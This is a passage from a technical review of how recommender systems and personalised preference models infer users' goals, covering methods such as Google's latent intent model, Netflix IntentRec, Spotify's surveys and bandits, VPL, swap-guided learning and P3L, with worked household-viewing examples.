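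The test of different decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one user. A person who opened an app 50 times a day would need 56 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would make the method practical but lose some of the differences between them.

The method had not been tested on real users when it was published. In their survey study, Bakhshi and colleagues tracked whether real users returned the next day, but they did not try to separate impulse from value, and either could lead a user to return.

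Even with unlimited data, the method identifies only a fast effect and a slow one. It assumes that the slow effect is value, but habit can make that assumption false. If months of watching moreish videos leave somebody in the habit of opening the app on every bus ride, the effect of those videos fades slowly, so the method counts it as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to value than engagement, and cite earlier evidence that value and retention go together.

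People also come back when they lack alternatives. If a town's only sports club posts its fixtures on one platform, parents will visit however poor the feed is. A constant need like this mostly raises the base rate *μ*, which the method credits to neither self. A temporary lack of alternatives is more misleading, because the method may credit the extra visits to whatever the user watched just before. For example, someone who is ill at home for two weeks visits more often because *W*, the value of their alternatives, has fallen.

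A user may also stay away because a recommendation was useful. A viewer who finds the repair video they needed has no reason to return until something else breaks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models another reason, which is that long use wears down a user's interest even though good recommendations raise the rate of use. A pause may mean that the user has had enough for now, even if the content was good.

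### Which self should count

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which no behavioural data could prove. The best argument for this assumption is that people side with the reflective self when they get the chance, for example by putting the chips out of reach or blocking an account. In their model, the reflective self takes the impulsive one into account when deciding whether to open the app, while the impulsive self reacts only to the current item. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite studies from 2016 and 2022 in which people induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This suggests that some use brings little benefit, but it doesn't show which videos a particular person would be better off without.

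A platform that acts on this assumption may be accused of paternalism, because it overrides what people choose in favour of what it thinks they would choose on reflection. It may also mistake its own taste for theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast moreish celebrity gossip with less moreish science videos, but somebody may be glad, on reflection, to have spent the evening on gossip. In both their model and Gul and Pesendorfer's, the pleasure of giving in to an impulse counts only if the person also values it on reflection.

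Considered preferences can also be mistaken. A viewer who plans in the morning to watch a documentary may come home exhausted and choose a comedy. That choice could be a lapse, or it could reflect tiredness the viewer didn't foresee. A system that attributes every such change to temptation doesn't account for this hidden context. People may also say in a survey that they prefer the documentary because it sounds more respectable.

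One reply to the charge of paternalism is that a platform can't avoid taking sides. It has to put something at the top of the feed, and ranking by engagement favours impulse wherever impulse and considered preference conflict. This is a good argument against treating engagement as neutral, but it doesn't justify letting the platform decide what people would want on reflection.

A better reply is to let users decide. Someone who turns off automatic play, or asks in the morning for an evening without short clips, has set the limit themselves, and the platform only carries it out. They should still be able to lift the limit, perhaps after a short delay, in case their earlier choice turns out to be wrong. The platform would still have to guess the considered preferences of people who never change the settings.

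The charge is harder to answer when a platform infers value from return visits. The user never stated the preference the system acts on, and probably doesn't know the system has inferred one. The platform could show its conclusion and ask whether it is right, for instance by offering to show fewer short clips. The user's answer would serve as a label and give the user the final say.

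## Commercial platforms that infer what a session is for

Large platforms usually guess what a session is for and act on the guess, because asking users to confirm every inference would interrupt too many sessions. *Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders* (Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at Google. The paper defines intent as what a user wants from the platform at the moment of a request, such as exploring new content, continuing from the last session or playing something in the background. The model represents intent as a latent variable *z*, a short list of numbers, rather than using a predefined list of intents, because people's reasons for browsing are often mixed and partly subconscious.

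### Fifteen minutes before and after

The model links two sets of observations. The first, *x*, covers the user's recent behaviour, such as the number of clicks and searches in the past 15 minutes, and context such as the time of day and the device. The second, *y*, covers behaviour in the next 15 minutes. Chang and colleagues assume that *x* doesn't help predict *y* once *z* is known, so *z* must account for the whole relationship between them.

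Three neural networks do the work, and each produces a normal distribution:

- The prior network, *p(z | x)*, estimates the intent from past behaviour and context.
- The encoder, *q(z | x, y)*, estimates the intent with hindsight, using the next 15 minutes as well.
- The decoder, *p(y | z)*, predicts the next 15 minutes from the intent alone.

This design is a variational autoencoder. Training maximises

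(average of log *p(y | z)* over values of *z* drawn from the encoder) − KL( *q(z | x, y)*, *p(z | x)* ).

The first term is high when the encoder's estimate of the intent lets the decoder reconstruct what the user did next. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. It keeps the estimate made after seeing what the user did next close to the one available beforehand. In early versions this term sometimes grew extremely large, so the researchers started both estimates near the same standard normal distribution and limited how far their variances could move.

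When a user opens the app, the next 15 minutes haven't happened yet, so the recommender can use only the prior network. It draws a value of *z*, adds it to a summary of the user's history and uses the result to calculate the probability of recommending each item. Two people with the same history can therefore get different recommendations if one of them has just been searching.

The researchers kept the recommender's training from changing *z*, so *z* summarises whatever helps predict the next 15 minutes of behaviour, whether or not that is a goal.

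A normal distribution, with its single peak, again fits poorly when the possible goals are distinct. Suppose the encoder puts sessions without the child at 0 and sessions with the child at 1. For the viewer who is with a child 30% of the time, the best-fitting prior without further evidence has a standard deviation of about 0.46 and a mean of 0.3, so its most probable value matches neither situation. Chang and colleagues propose a latent variable with separate categories as future work, mainly because it would be easier to interpret.

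### Surprise and enjoyment

To find out what *z* had captured, Chang and colleagues used the KL divergence as a measure of surprise. Suppose the intent is a single number, and the prior network gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If hindsight only narrows the standard deviation to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.32. If hindsight also moves the mean to 2, the divergence rises to about 2.32.

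Average surprise was higher when people consumed an item or topic that was new to them, and when they started or stopped searching. The result for searching is nearly circular, because search counts are among the encoder's inputs. The results for new items are more informative, but an unusual choice is hard to predict whatever the reason for it. For example, a parent's first cartoon with a child and an animation fan's first documentary could be equally surprising.

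The researchers then ran a three-week live A/B test on a platform with billions of users, comparing the existing recommender with and without the latent intent. With it, users' enjoyment rose by 0.07% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.11%), and the number of different topics they interacted with rose by 0.10% (0.08% to 0.13%). The paper doesn't explain how Google measured enjoyment.

These are gains of 7 and 10 parts in 10,000, though even that may be valuable on such a large platform. The recommender in the test was only one of several sources of candidates, which a separate system then ranked, so its influence on what people saw was limited. Enjoyment trended upwards during the test, and Chang and colleagues suggest that users were changing in response to the recommendations. Since both recommenders kept learning from new interactions, the trend could also mean that the new one was still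 improving.

### What a live test can show

Given the random assignment, the added module probably caused the gains, but the inferred intent may not be why it helped. The module may instead have helped by giving the recommender information it previously lacked, such as counts of recent searches, or by spreading recommendations over more topics through the random draws of *z*. The paper reports neither a comparison with a recommender that received *x* directly, which would test the first explanation, nor an experiment that shuffled the values of *z* between users, which would test the second.

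Even a useful latent variable may not represent the user's goal. Suppose the viewer in the running example uses a phone in half of all sessions, always alone, and the television in the other half. The child is present in 30% of all sessions, all of them on the television, which makes up 60% of television sessions. If the latent variable tracked only the device, the system would show the thriller on the phone, worth 1.0, and the cartoon on the television, worth 0.68 on average. The viewer's average value would rise from 0.60 to 0.84. A live test would show a large improvement, but the system would still show a cartoon every time the parent watched television alone.

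A live test can also lead a company to reject a system that infers goals correctly. Suppose people open a video app in 20% of sessions to look up one thing, which takes them 10 minutes, and watch for 20 minutes in the rest. A new system recognises the first kind of session and cuts it to 2 minutes, while better suggestions lengthen the others to 21. Average viewing falls from 18 minutes to 17.2. If the company judges the test by viewing time, it will abandon a system that served users better in both kinds of session. Longer tests and measures such as return visits reduce this risk. Bakhshi and colleagues proposed their survey question about returning partly because they consider short-term engagement too noisy.

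Simulations avoid the problem of the unknown goal because developers specify the users' goals themselves. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google simulator that has access to each simulated user's latent state but can withhold part of it from the recommender. Developers can then compare the state the recommender infers with the true one. The result depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

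### Intents from Netflix's logs

Netflix's *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) defines intent more concretely, as a mixture of four facts that the service already logs: the type of action (such as discovering something new or continuing a series), the genre, whether the title is a film or a show, and how long ago it came out. One neural network predicts these facts for the user's next interaction. The model then combines the predictions, giving each a learned weight, and passes the result to a second network that predicts the next title.

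The model also treats recent behaviour separately from long-term taste. Oh and Feng's example is someone who watches horror films with friends but not alone. To capture such changes, the model summarises everything the user did within a set period, such as the past hour, day or week. They report that the model predicted both the next intent and the next title better than earlier models on Netflix data.

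The log records each of these facts, so Netflix can check its predictions precisely. But the facts don't show why a person watched something. A parent who starts the next episode of a cartoon for a child produces the same labels (continuing, animation, show) as an adult who follows the series. Successful title predictions don't validate the intents either, because the second network also receives the user's history directly. Oh and Feng therefore expect wrong intent predictions to do little harm.

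Training weights each interaction in proportion to its length, because longer viewing has more business value. A two-hour film therefore counts four times as much as a half-hour comedy. If impulse keeps people watching, the model learns most from the sessions most influenced by impulse.

In May 2025, Basilico and others presented a successor, FM-Intent, on Netflix's technology blog. According to *Hierarchical Multi-Task Learning for Intent Prediction in Recommender Systems* (2025), a summary by the machine-learning software company ZenML, FM-Intent adds the same two-stage approach to the large general model that Netflix uses to predict what people will watch next. The intents are still categories such as discovering or continuing, genre and type of content, so FM-Intent has the same difficulty with the parent and the animation fan.

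### Acting without naming the intent

A platform can also adapt to a session without estimating an intent. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), a Spotify paper, trains a contextual bandit to choose from a fixed set of mixes of content types, such as music and podcasts. The context includes the device, the listener's demographics and how much of each type they have played over various periods. The reward is 1 if the listener engages with the recommendations and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the bandit on two weeks of logs and evaluated it on a third week.

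Inferring a session's purpose from context suits someone who plays podcasts in the car and music at home, because the device may be enough to tell the two apart. It helps less when the context looks the same but the purpose differs.

A platform can also offer something for each likely purpose and let the user choose. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that Netflix, Spotify and Amazon commonly show several lists on their landing pages, each for a different possible intent. With rows of thrillers, documentaries and cartoons, the viewer could pick the best title whether or not the child was there, and the system wouldn't have to infer which was the case. It would still have to choose which row to put at the top. If it chose wrong, the viewer would have to scroll a little, which is much better than a thriller starting by itself in front of a child.

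Platforms can sometimes check an inferred intent against what the user does later. *Understanding User Booking Intent at Airbnb* (2024) describes how the company infers where a guest may want to go and uses the guess to recommend destinations by email. If the guest later searches for a place or books a stay, Airbnb can compare its guess with the destination they entered, although the email may have influenced their choice. Television viewers rarely state their purpose as clearly as a guest entering a destination.

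### A success threshold for each group of listeners

Whether a recommendation worked may depend on what the session was for. In 2019, a music-streaming service's bandit counted a recommendation as a success if the listener streamed it for at least 30 seconds. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (Dragone, Mehrotra and Lalmas, 2019) replaced this fixed rule with one that depended on the listener and the content.

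They arranged the streaming data in a matrix of users by content and applied co-clustering, which groups users and content at the same time. Each combination of a user group and a content group forms a block, and the streaming times within a block determine what counts as success there. The new rewards improved the expected stream rate by more than 25% over the 30-second rule.

Suppose the threshold is the median streaming time in each block. If people who use piano playlists to fall asleep typically stream them for three hours, a 40-second stream would count as a failure. For a group that plays two-minute news bulletins, a 30-second threshold would be too low and a three-hour threshold would be impossible to meet. The same listener can have different thresholds for piano and funk because they are in different content groups. This would suit the Spotify engineer who slept to one and worked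 to the other, but it can't distinguish between two uses of the same playlist.

A threshold based on past behaviour may also hide dissatisfaction. If the service has always recommended badly to some group, the group's members will have stopped most streams early. Their median streaming time will therefore be low, and the system will count the same poor recommendations as successes about half of the time. Streaming times alone can't show whether a group prefers short sessions or dislikes its recommendations. A higher stream rate can't show this either, because it is another measure of the same behaviour.

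### Asking people what they came for

Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021), in *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, summarise another Spotify study from 2019, in which they and their colleagues asked listeners directly about their intents. They began with interviews, then ran a large in-app survey, and used logs to check the intents they had identified. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, add that the study included 12 interviews and a survey of 3 million sampled iPhone users in the United States, of whom 4.5% responded. A variant of the Chinese restaurant process grouped the free-text answers.

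This produced eight intents: getting quickly to saved music, discovering something new to play now, matching a mood or activity, finding something specific, playing music in the background, saving music for later, exploring an artist or album more deeply, and being on the home page only because it appeared first.

Spotify used the answers to study how behaviour relates to satisfaction, whereas Meta used its survey to train a ranking model. Spotify's data covered 200,000 judgments by 116,000 users. A single model for all sessions predicted satisfaction little better than chance, even with the stated intent as an input, and did worse without it. Separate models for each intent did much better. A multi-level model, which treats the intents as distinct but shares information between them, was over 20% more accurate than the single model. It also beat seven of the eight separate models, by 4%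 to 14%, and roughly matched the eighth.

A hypothetical example shows how a single model can fail. Half of listeners want quick access to saved music, and scrolling lowers their chance of satisfaction from 90% to 50%. The other half want to browse, and scrolling raises theirs from 50% to 90%. If half of each group scrolls, satisfaction is 70% with or without scrolling, so scrolling appears unrelated to satisfaction. Adding intent as a separate input to a simple model doesn't help, because average satisfaction is also 70% in both groups. The model has to let the effect of scrolling depend on intent.

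Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with just over a million users, between November 2021 and January 2022. Their survey appeared after seven seconds on the home page and had a 3% response rate, which gave 2,632 complete answers. People could choose several intents, rather than only one as in Spotify's survey, and they chose 2.18 on average. A model that gives each session exactly one goal would therefore often be too simple.

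The table shows how well a simple model predicted the ratings with and without the stated intents. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Rating to predict | Accuracy without intent | Accuracy with intent | F1 without intent | F1 with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 out of 5 | 81% | 81% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 out of 5 | 46% | 47% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 out of 5 | 87% | 92% | 0.19 | 0.21 |

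Bénédict and colleagues conclude that intent matters at least for dissatisfied users, but their evidence is weak. The precision and recall they report imply that only about 6% of respondents gave the lowest rating, so a model that never predicted dissatisfaction would be right about 94% of the time. With intent added, the model raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer of the dissatisfied users, and the gain in F1 is much smaller than its variation between test sets. This model adjusted only the baseline level of satisfaction for each intent, so scrolling or searching had the same effect on its predictions whatever the intent. Separate models for each intent could let these effects differ, but some had only a few hundred sessions to learn from.

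Both studies took the intent from people's answers, so neither tested whether a system could infer it. Cheng, Lo and Leskovec (2017) came closer in *Predicting Intent Using Activity Logs*. They surveyed nearly 6,000 users of Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, about how specific their goals were and how far ahead they were looking, then compared the answers with the users' activity. According to Bénédict and colleagues, a simple model could predict the stated intent early in a session. Google did not make this kind of comparison when it evaluated *z*, and the intents in IntentRec come from Netflix's logs.

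Surveying users can also change what they do. Videoland users added an average of 0.03 titles per session to their watchlists, but those who reached the survey question that mentioned watchlists added 0.09. People who use watchlists may have been more willing to answer, or the question may have shown some users that the watchlist button existed.

The Videoland survey also ran only in desktop browsers, which accounted for 10% of sessions. The researchers left out television, the most used device, because viewers are leaning back and typing with a remote control is difficult. The answers therefore provide little evidence about evening television viewing, when a parent may be choosing for a child.

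## Preference models with a hidden variable for each person

A platform that asks people what they want has to predict their preferences for the rest of the catalogue from a few answers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a latent variable for each person. The method, VPL, has the same basic design as Google's model of session intent, but learns from comparisons and produces a reward function.

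### From a few answers to a reward function

VPL starts with several comparisons made by one person. An encoder network turns them into a normal distribution over *z*, a list of numbers that represents whatever makes this person choose differently from others. A second network, the reward model, takes an option *a* and a value of *z* and calculates a reward *r(a, z)*. For each value of *z*, the Bradley-Terry rule turns these rewards into choice probabilities.

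Nobody tells the networks what a person's *z* should be. Each training step picks a person, gives the encoder some of their comparisons, and has the reward model predict a comparison by the same person. Training maximises

(average of log P(the person's choice, given *z*) over values of *z* drawn from the encoder) − KL( *q(z | the person's comparisons)*, *p(z)* ).

As in Google's model, the first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalises the encoder for moving its distribution *q* away from the prior *p*. Google's prior depended on the session's context, but here it is the same standard normal distribution for everyone, because the system has no information about a person who hasn't answered yet.

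A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their *z* from the answers, and the system uses the matching reward function without further training. Distributional preference learning gives a title the same range of values for every viewer, whereas VPL can give it a high reward for one viewer and a low reward for another.

A question reveals nothing if everybody answers it the same way, so Poddar and colleagues pick the questions expected to reveal the most about *z*. Asking a household to choose between a thriller and a cartoon, for example, would reveal a lot. In simulation, choosing questions this way required half as many answers to match the performance of randomly chosen questions.

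### Putting everyone on one scale

Comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's rewards. If someone always chooses one option over another, the model can keep improving its fit by widening the gap between the two options' rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of *z* produced rewards of very different sizes.

This affects a policy that has to serve many people, because the people with the largest rewards dominate its training. It also matters when a system can't identify who is watching and has to average the rewards of the possible viewers. It doesn't affect predictions of one person's choices.

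To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average predicted probability that the person would prefer that option to the others in the dataset. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count, calculated separately for each value of *z*.

If the viewer who is sometimes with a child chooses without error, the new rewards when alone are 0.83 for the thriller, 0.50 for the documentary and 0.17 for the cartoon. With the child, the thriller and the cartoon swap values. These rewards work well when the child's presence is known. If the system has only the estimate of a 30% chance that the child is there, averaging the rewards gives the same Borda counts as the single score, with the thriller first.

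### Simulated robots and chatbot raters

The first experiments used simulated robots whose users wanted different things. In a maze, users preferred one of two destinations, or one of ten in a harder version. A robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, and a household robot had to put a bowl in one of five. A fourth task was to sort kitchen objects by either material or function.

Policies trained with VPL completed more tasks than those trained with a single reward or with distributional preference learning. In the two-destination maze, VPL did about as well as a method given the true goals. The single reward averaged the destinations and led the robot to a place no user wanted. VPL also kept its advantage when the researchers increased the number of users in the bowl task to 100, although five locations allow only 120 possible rankings.

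In the sorting task, some objects belong in the same place under both rules, so seeing where a user keeps them doesn't reveal which rule the user follows. The robot became more accurate as the number of questions grew, since a longer list was more likely to include an object that the two rules place differently.

The language experiments started with an artificial dataset about pets. Its two types of user liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other preferred cats. A second dataset, UltraFeedback-P, used existing ratings of chatbot answers. One simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. A version with four users added one who chose the more truthful answer and one who chose the answer that followed instructions better. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by reward models based on GPT-2,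 a small language model from 2019.

| Method | Pets, all pairs | Pets, dogs against cats | Two chatbot users | Four chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 94.9 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional | 95.0 | 70.6 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

The first column shows that an overall score can easily hide a failure. The users disagreed about only one of the six possible pairs of animals, so a model with no information about individuals still scored 95%. The researchers removed every pair on which the two chatbot users agreed, so a single reward could do no better than guessing. With the larger Llama 2 model, VPL scored 76.4% on that dataset and the single reward scored 47.2%.

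The test conditions favoured VPL because Poddar and colleagues filtered out uninformative questions and every simulated user followed one rule consistently. They simulated users because no large dataset recorded the preferences of a varied group of real people. They also tested VPL with a single type of user, to check that adding the hidden variable does no harm when everyone agrees. VPL scored 77.2% and the ordinary reward model 77.0%.

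### When the model ignores the latent variable

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's encoder ended up producing the same distribution for everyone in many of their runs. The reward model then had no information to distinguish one person from another, so it used one set of rewards for all of them. This failure, called posterior collapse, has long been known in variational autoencoders but had not previously been reported in preference learning.

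The training objective makes collapse possible. Suppose *z* is a single number, and the encoder separates two equally common types of user by placing one at 1 and the other at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL penalty is then about 0.82. If knowing the type raises the accuracy of one prediction from 50% to 90%, the first term improves by only about 0.37. When both terms have equal weight, the model scores better on the objective if the encoder ignores the difference and matches the prior, which reduces the penalty to zero.

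Developers can reduce the weight on the penalty, but Kim and Kim had already set it as low as 0.0000003. At that weight, the penalty could hardly outweigh a useful signal, so it seems more likely that the encoder often failed to find one. Kim and Kim suggest that people's choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress into *z*, while the reward model can already predict many choices from the texts alone. Once the reward model stops using *z*, even a tiny penalty pushes the encoder towards the prior.

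On the pets data, VPL scored 99.7% with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but only 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that a more capable reward model can more easily predict preferences without using *z*.

### Training with an opposite user

Kim and Kim developed their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, after comparing runs that had collapsed with runs that hadn't. They reversed every choice in a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In collapsed runs, the encoder gave both users the same distribution over *z*, while in the other runs, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same.

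They turned this pattern into an extra training loss:

½(1 + cos(*μ*, *μ*′)) + *η* · ½(1 − cos(*ℓ*, *ℓ*′)).

Here *μ* and *ℓ* are the mean and the logarithm of the variance for the real user, and *μ*′ and *ℓ*′ are the same quantities for the opposite user. The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The first part is therefore zero when the means are opposite, and the second part is zero when the log-variances point the same way. The weight *η* is set to 0.1, so the first part counts more.

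Reversing every choice the viewer makes alone gives exactly the choices the viewer makes with the child. A user with opposite preferences is usually less realistic. In the pets data, for example, both types of user rank rabbits last, so reversing either ranking would put rabbits first.

The method has two other components. The first reshapes the normal distribution in a series of reversible steps so that it can have more than one peak. In each step, the shift depends only on information that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the stretch depends only on information that stays the same. The second lets the reward model adjust how strongly *z* affects each prediction.

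Kim and Kim ran all their tests on their own versions of the pets and chatbot data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a single reward scored about 62% on their data for two chatbot users, compared with about 50% on the 2024 data, so the accuracies in the two papers aren't comparable.

| Method | Pets | Two chatbot users | Four chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
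| Distributional | 61.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed completely at all three penalty weights and both model sizes. The swap-guided method never collapsed, and it predicted about five percentage points more of the choices correctly. With two types, its gain was only about one point. In that test, 91% of the numbers in VPL's latent variable varied noticeably between users, yet VPL's accuracy was the same as a single reward's. A developer therefore can't assume that *z* has captured anything useful about preferences just because it varies.

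The components depended on each other. With four types of user, the reshaped distribution alone reached 59.1% accuracy, and adding the swap loss raised this to 62.1%. Without the reshaping, the swap loss and the adjustable reward model together reached 56.9% and still collapsed. The adjustable reward model helped most when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, raising accuracy from 58.1% to 61.4%.

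Kim and Kim name sparse data as one cause of collapse, but their test complicates that explanation. When they cut the encoder's input from a maximum of eight comparisons per user to between two and four, the share of VPL's latent numbers that were active rose from zero to 31%. VPL's accuracy still only matched the single reward's, at 56.9%. The swap-guided method scored 58.1%, having lost most of its advantage with so few comparisons.

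### Learning from an anonymised crowd

All of these methods need comparisons grouped by person. The data can leave out people's names, but without the grouping, the encoder can't infer a hidden variable for each person.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, drop this requirement for the training data. Their method, P3L, replaces VPL's encoder of people with a description of the options and a list of the main ways in which people's choices vary. It has four steps:

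1. Turn every recorded robot run into a list of numbers without using any preferences. The network sees the same run twice with different parts hidden, and learns to give the two versions similar numbers and other runs different ones.
2. For each comparison, subtract the numbers of the rejected run from those of the preferred run.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these differences. This standard technique finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.
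4. Keep both ends of each direction, since one user may like what another dislikes.

In a film catalogue, one direction might run from thrillers to cartoons. The analysis could find this direction in many people's pooled choices, because some people tend to choose thrillers and others tend to choose cartoons.

After a new user answers some questions, P3L weights each end of each direction by how well it predicts the answers, then adds the weighted directions to get a reward. Suppose there is one direction, the options differ by one unit along it each time, and the user always picks the thriller. The thriller end gives each answer a 73% probability and the cartoon end gives it 27%, so these become the weights. Because the formula averages over answers, ten consistent answers give the same weights as one. Under Bayes' rule, ten such answers would make the thriller end almost certain. The ranking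 is still correct in this example, but the weights are a poor measure of how strongly the answers support each end.

The tests covered simulated driving, an arm reaching for targets, a walking humanoid and a kitchen robot with two, three or four possible tasks. Each simulated user cared about exactly one objective. A second version of P3L used each user's identity, as VPL does. The table gives prediction accuracy on held-out comparisons.

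| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 53.2% | 51.4% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The anonymous version predicted choices better than VPL on every task, but better predictions didn't always produce better behaviour. In the kitchen with two tasks, its robot did what the user wanted in 33% of attempts, compared with 36% for VPL and 83% for P3L with identities. With four tasks, the rates were 5%, 10% and 66%. The anonymous version beat VPL only with three tasks, by 24% to 13%. Knowing who made each choice therefore improved the robot's behaviour much more than one would expect from the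 accuracy figures.

The comparison with VPL is also uneven. P3L used 250 answers per user on the humanoid task and up to 180 on the kitchen task, but Kalra and colleagues had to limit VPL's encoder to one comparison at a time on the humanoid task and 20 on the kitchen task because training broke down with more. They call this breakdown posterior collapse, but they describe an encoder that produced invalid numbers. That differs from the fault Kim and Kim found, where training finishes normally and the model ignores *z*.

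P3L adapted well to users whose goal was missing from the training data. In the reaching task, Kalra and colleagues trained on three goals and tested on the fourth. After 30 answers, the anonymous version predicted 94% of the new user's choices, compared with 42% for VPL. VPL predicted every test answer correctly for one new goal and none for another, so its estimate of *z* evidently did not adjust to the new user's answers. Each user had only 15 test questions.

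### Adapting from examples alone

Another approach replaces the separate encoder and the list of directions with in-context learning, the ability of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a transformer some comparisons from one type of person, followed by an unanswered one, and trains it to predict the missing choice. A new person only has to supply new examples.

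Sun and colleagues prove that this can fail for people unlike those in the training data, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that multiplies each choice by the difference between the two options, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule. How often someone chooses an option doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of their preference, because it can't exceed 100%. A rule that gives the right estimate for a strength of 1 would therefore estimate a strength of 4 as about 2.1. If a parent cares four times as much about avoiding violence as about humour, the system would treat the difference as roughly twofold and might recommend a violent comedy.

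Sun and colleagues prove that the fixed linear rule fails to recover the strength of each preference from choices. Their conclusion that choices alone don't contain enough information goes further than this proof. If one person follows the Bradley-Terry rule, unlimited choices between sufficiently varied options do determine that strength.

Their solution is to record how long people take to choose. In a common psychological model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to fast decisions. Code a choice as 1 for the second option and −1 for the first. Under this model, and with time measured in suitable units,

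strength of preference = ½ × (average choice / average response time).

For a strength of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For a strength of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12. The average choice divided by the average time is twice the strength in both cases, so a fixed linear rule is now enough to recover the strength.

In a synthetic test with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar types of person, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar ones. A second test used real choices between pairs of foods by 42 people. With 16 examples, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for unfamiliar people and from 67.5% to 71.0% for familiar people. This dataset is small, but it is the only evidence from real people in these four papers.

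P3L can train on answers that aren't grouped by person and needs grouped answers only from the new user, while the transformer also needs grouped examples in training. The theory behind the response times also averages over several people of the same type who answer the same question, so it requires knowing each person's type. Response times would be hard to interpret in a living room, where a viewer may pause because they are undecided or because a child is talking.

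### A child joins halfway through

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* states the assumption behind grouped data, which is that all the comparisons in a group come from the same hidden context and reflect the same values. A shared television account can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a viewer chooses eight times between a thriller and a cartoon. The viewer picks the thriller the first four times, then a child comes in and the viewer picks the cartoon the other four times.

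Poddar and colleagues ran a similar test by reversing some of the answers given to a trained encoder. VPL still beat a single reward with a quarter of the answers reversed, but had no advantage with half reversed. P3L would do no better with the viewer's answers, because both ends of the direction from thrillers to cartoons would explain them equally well, get equal weights and cancel out. The simplified transformer would also compute an average of zero and predict that the viewer has no preference, although the viewer has a clear preference in each situation.

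Using response times would change the result without solving the problem. The thriller is worth 0.8 more than the cartoon when the viewer is alone and 3.0 less when the child is there. If the system could infer these strengths exactly from response times, the average would be −1.1 and it would choose the cartoon. For a viewer who is with the child half of the time, the cartoon is the better single choice, but it is still wrong whenever they are alone.

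Grouping by account does more damage if it affects the training data too. Suppose every account resembles the viewer's, with 70% of the comparisons made alone and 30% with a child, and the encoder receives comparisons from random evenings. Those comparisons don't indicate whether the child is present on the evening the model has to predict. The model can then do no better than learn an average preference, which gives a 70% chance of picking the thriller over the documentary on any evening. That prediction is wrong for every evening, because the viewer always picks the thriller when alone and never with the child.

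The ranking for this average person can also match one context's ranking instead of being a compromise. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proves that a single reward reproduces one context's entire ranking once that context supplies a large enough share of the comparisons. For the viewer's three titles, any share above two-thirds is enough, so the evening comparisons, at 70%, determine the whole order.

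A service could instead group comparisons by session, or by half an hour of viewing. Shorter groups are less likely to mix two goals, but they also contain fewer choices, and even the swap-guided method gained little from two to four comparisons. P3L avoids mixed groups in training because it doesn't use groups there. But in its tests, each new user still had to answer between 15 and 250 questions, and a user's goal could change partway through, for example if a child walks in.

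## Why anonymous choices leave the operative goal ambiguous

Some datasets record neither the person nor the session behind each choice. Suppose a service asks 1,000 people to pick between a thriller and a cartoon, keeps no names, and finds that 500 pick each. The even split could mean that both titles suit everyone about equally, or that the service has two audiences who need different recommendations.

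### Three populations behind an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this result. Everyone may choose at random, leaning one way now and the other a minute later. Half may firmly prefer the thriller and half the cartoon. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick a title only because the form requires an answer.

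To separate these cases, they code an answer as 1 for the thriller, −1 for the cartoon and 0 for no strict preference. Each person has a hidden type *z* that stays the same if the service asks again. A person of type *z* gives an average answer of *m(z)*, and has no strict preference with probability *a(z)*. Three quantities describe the population:

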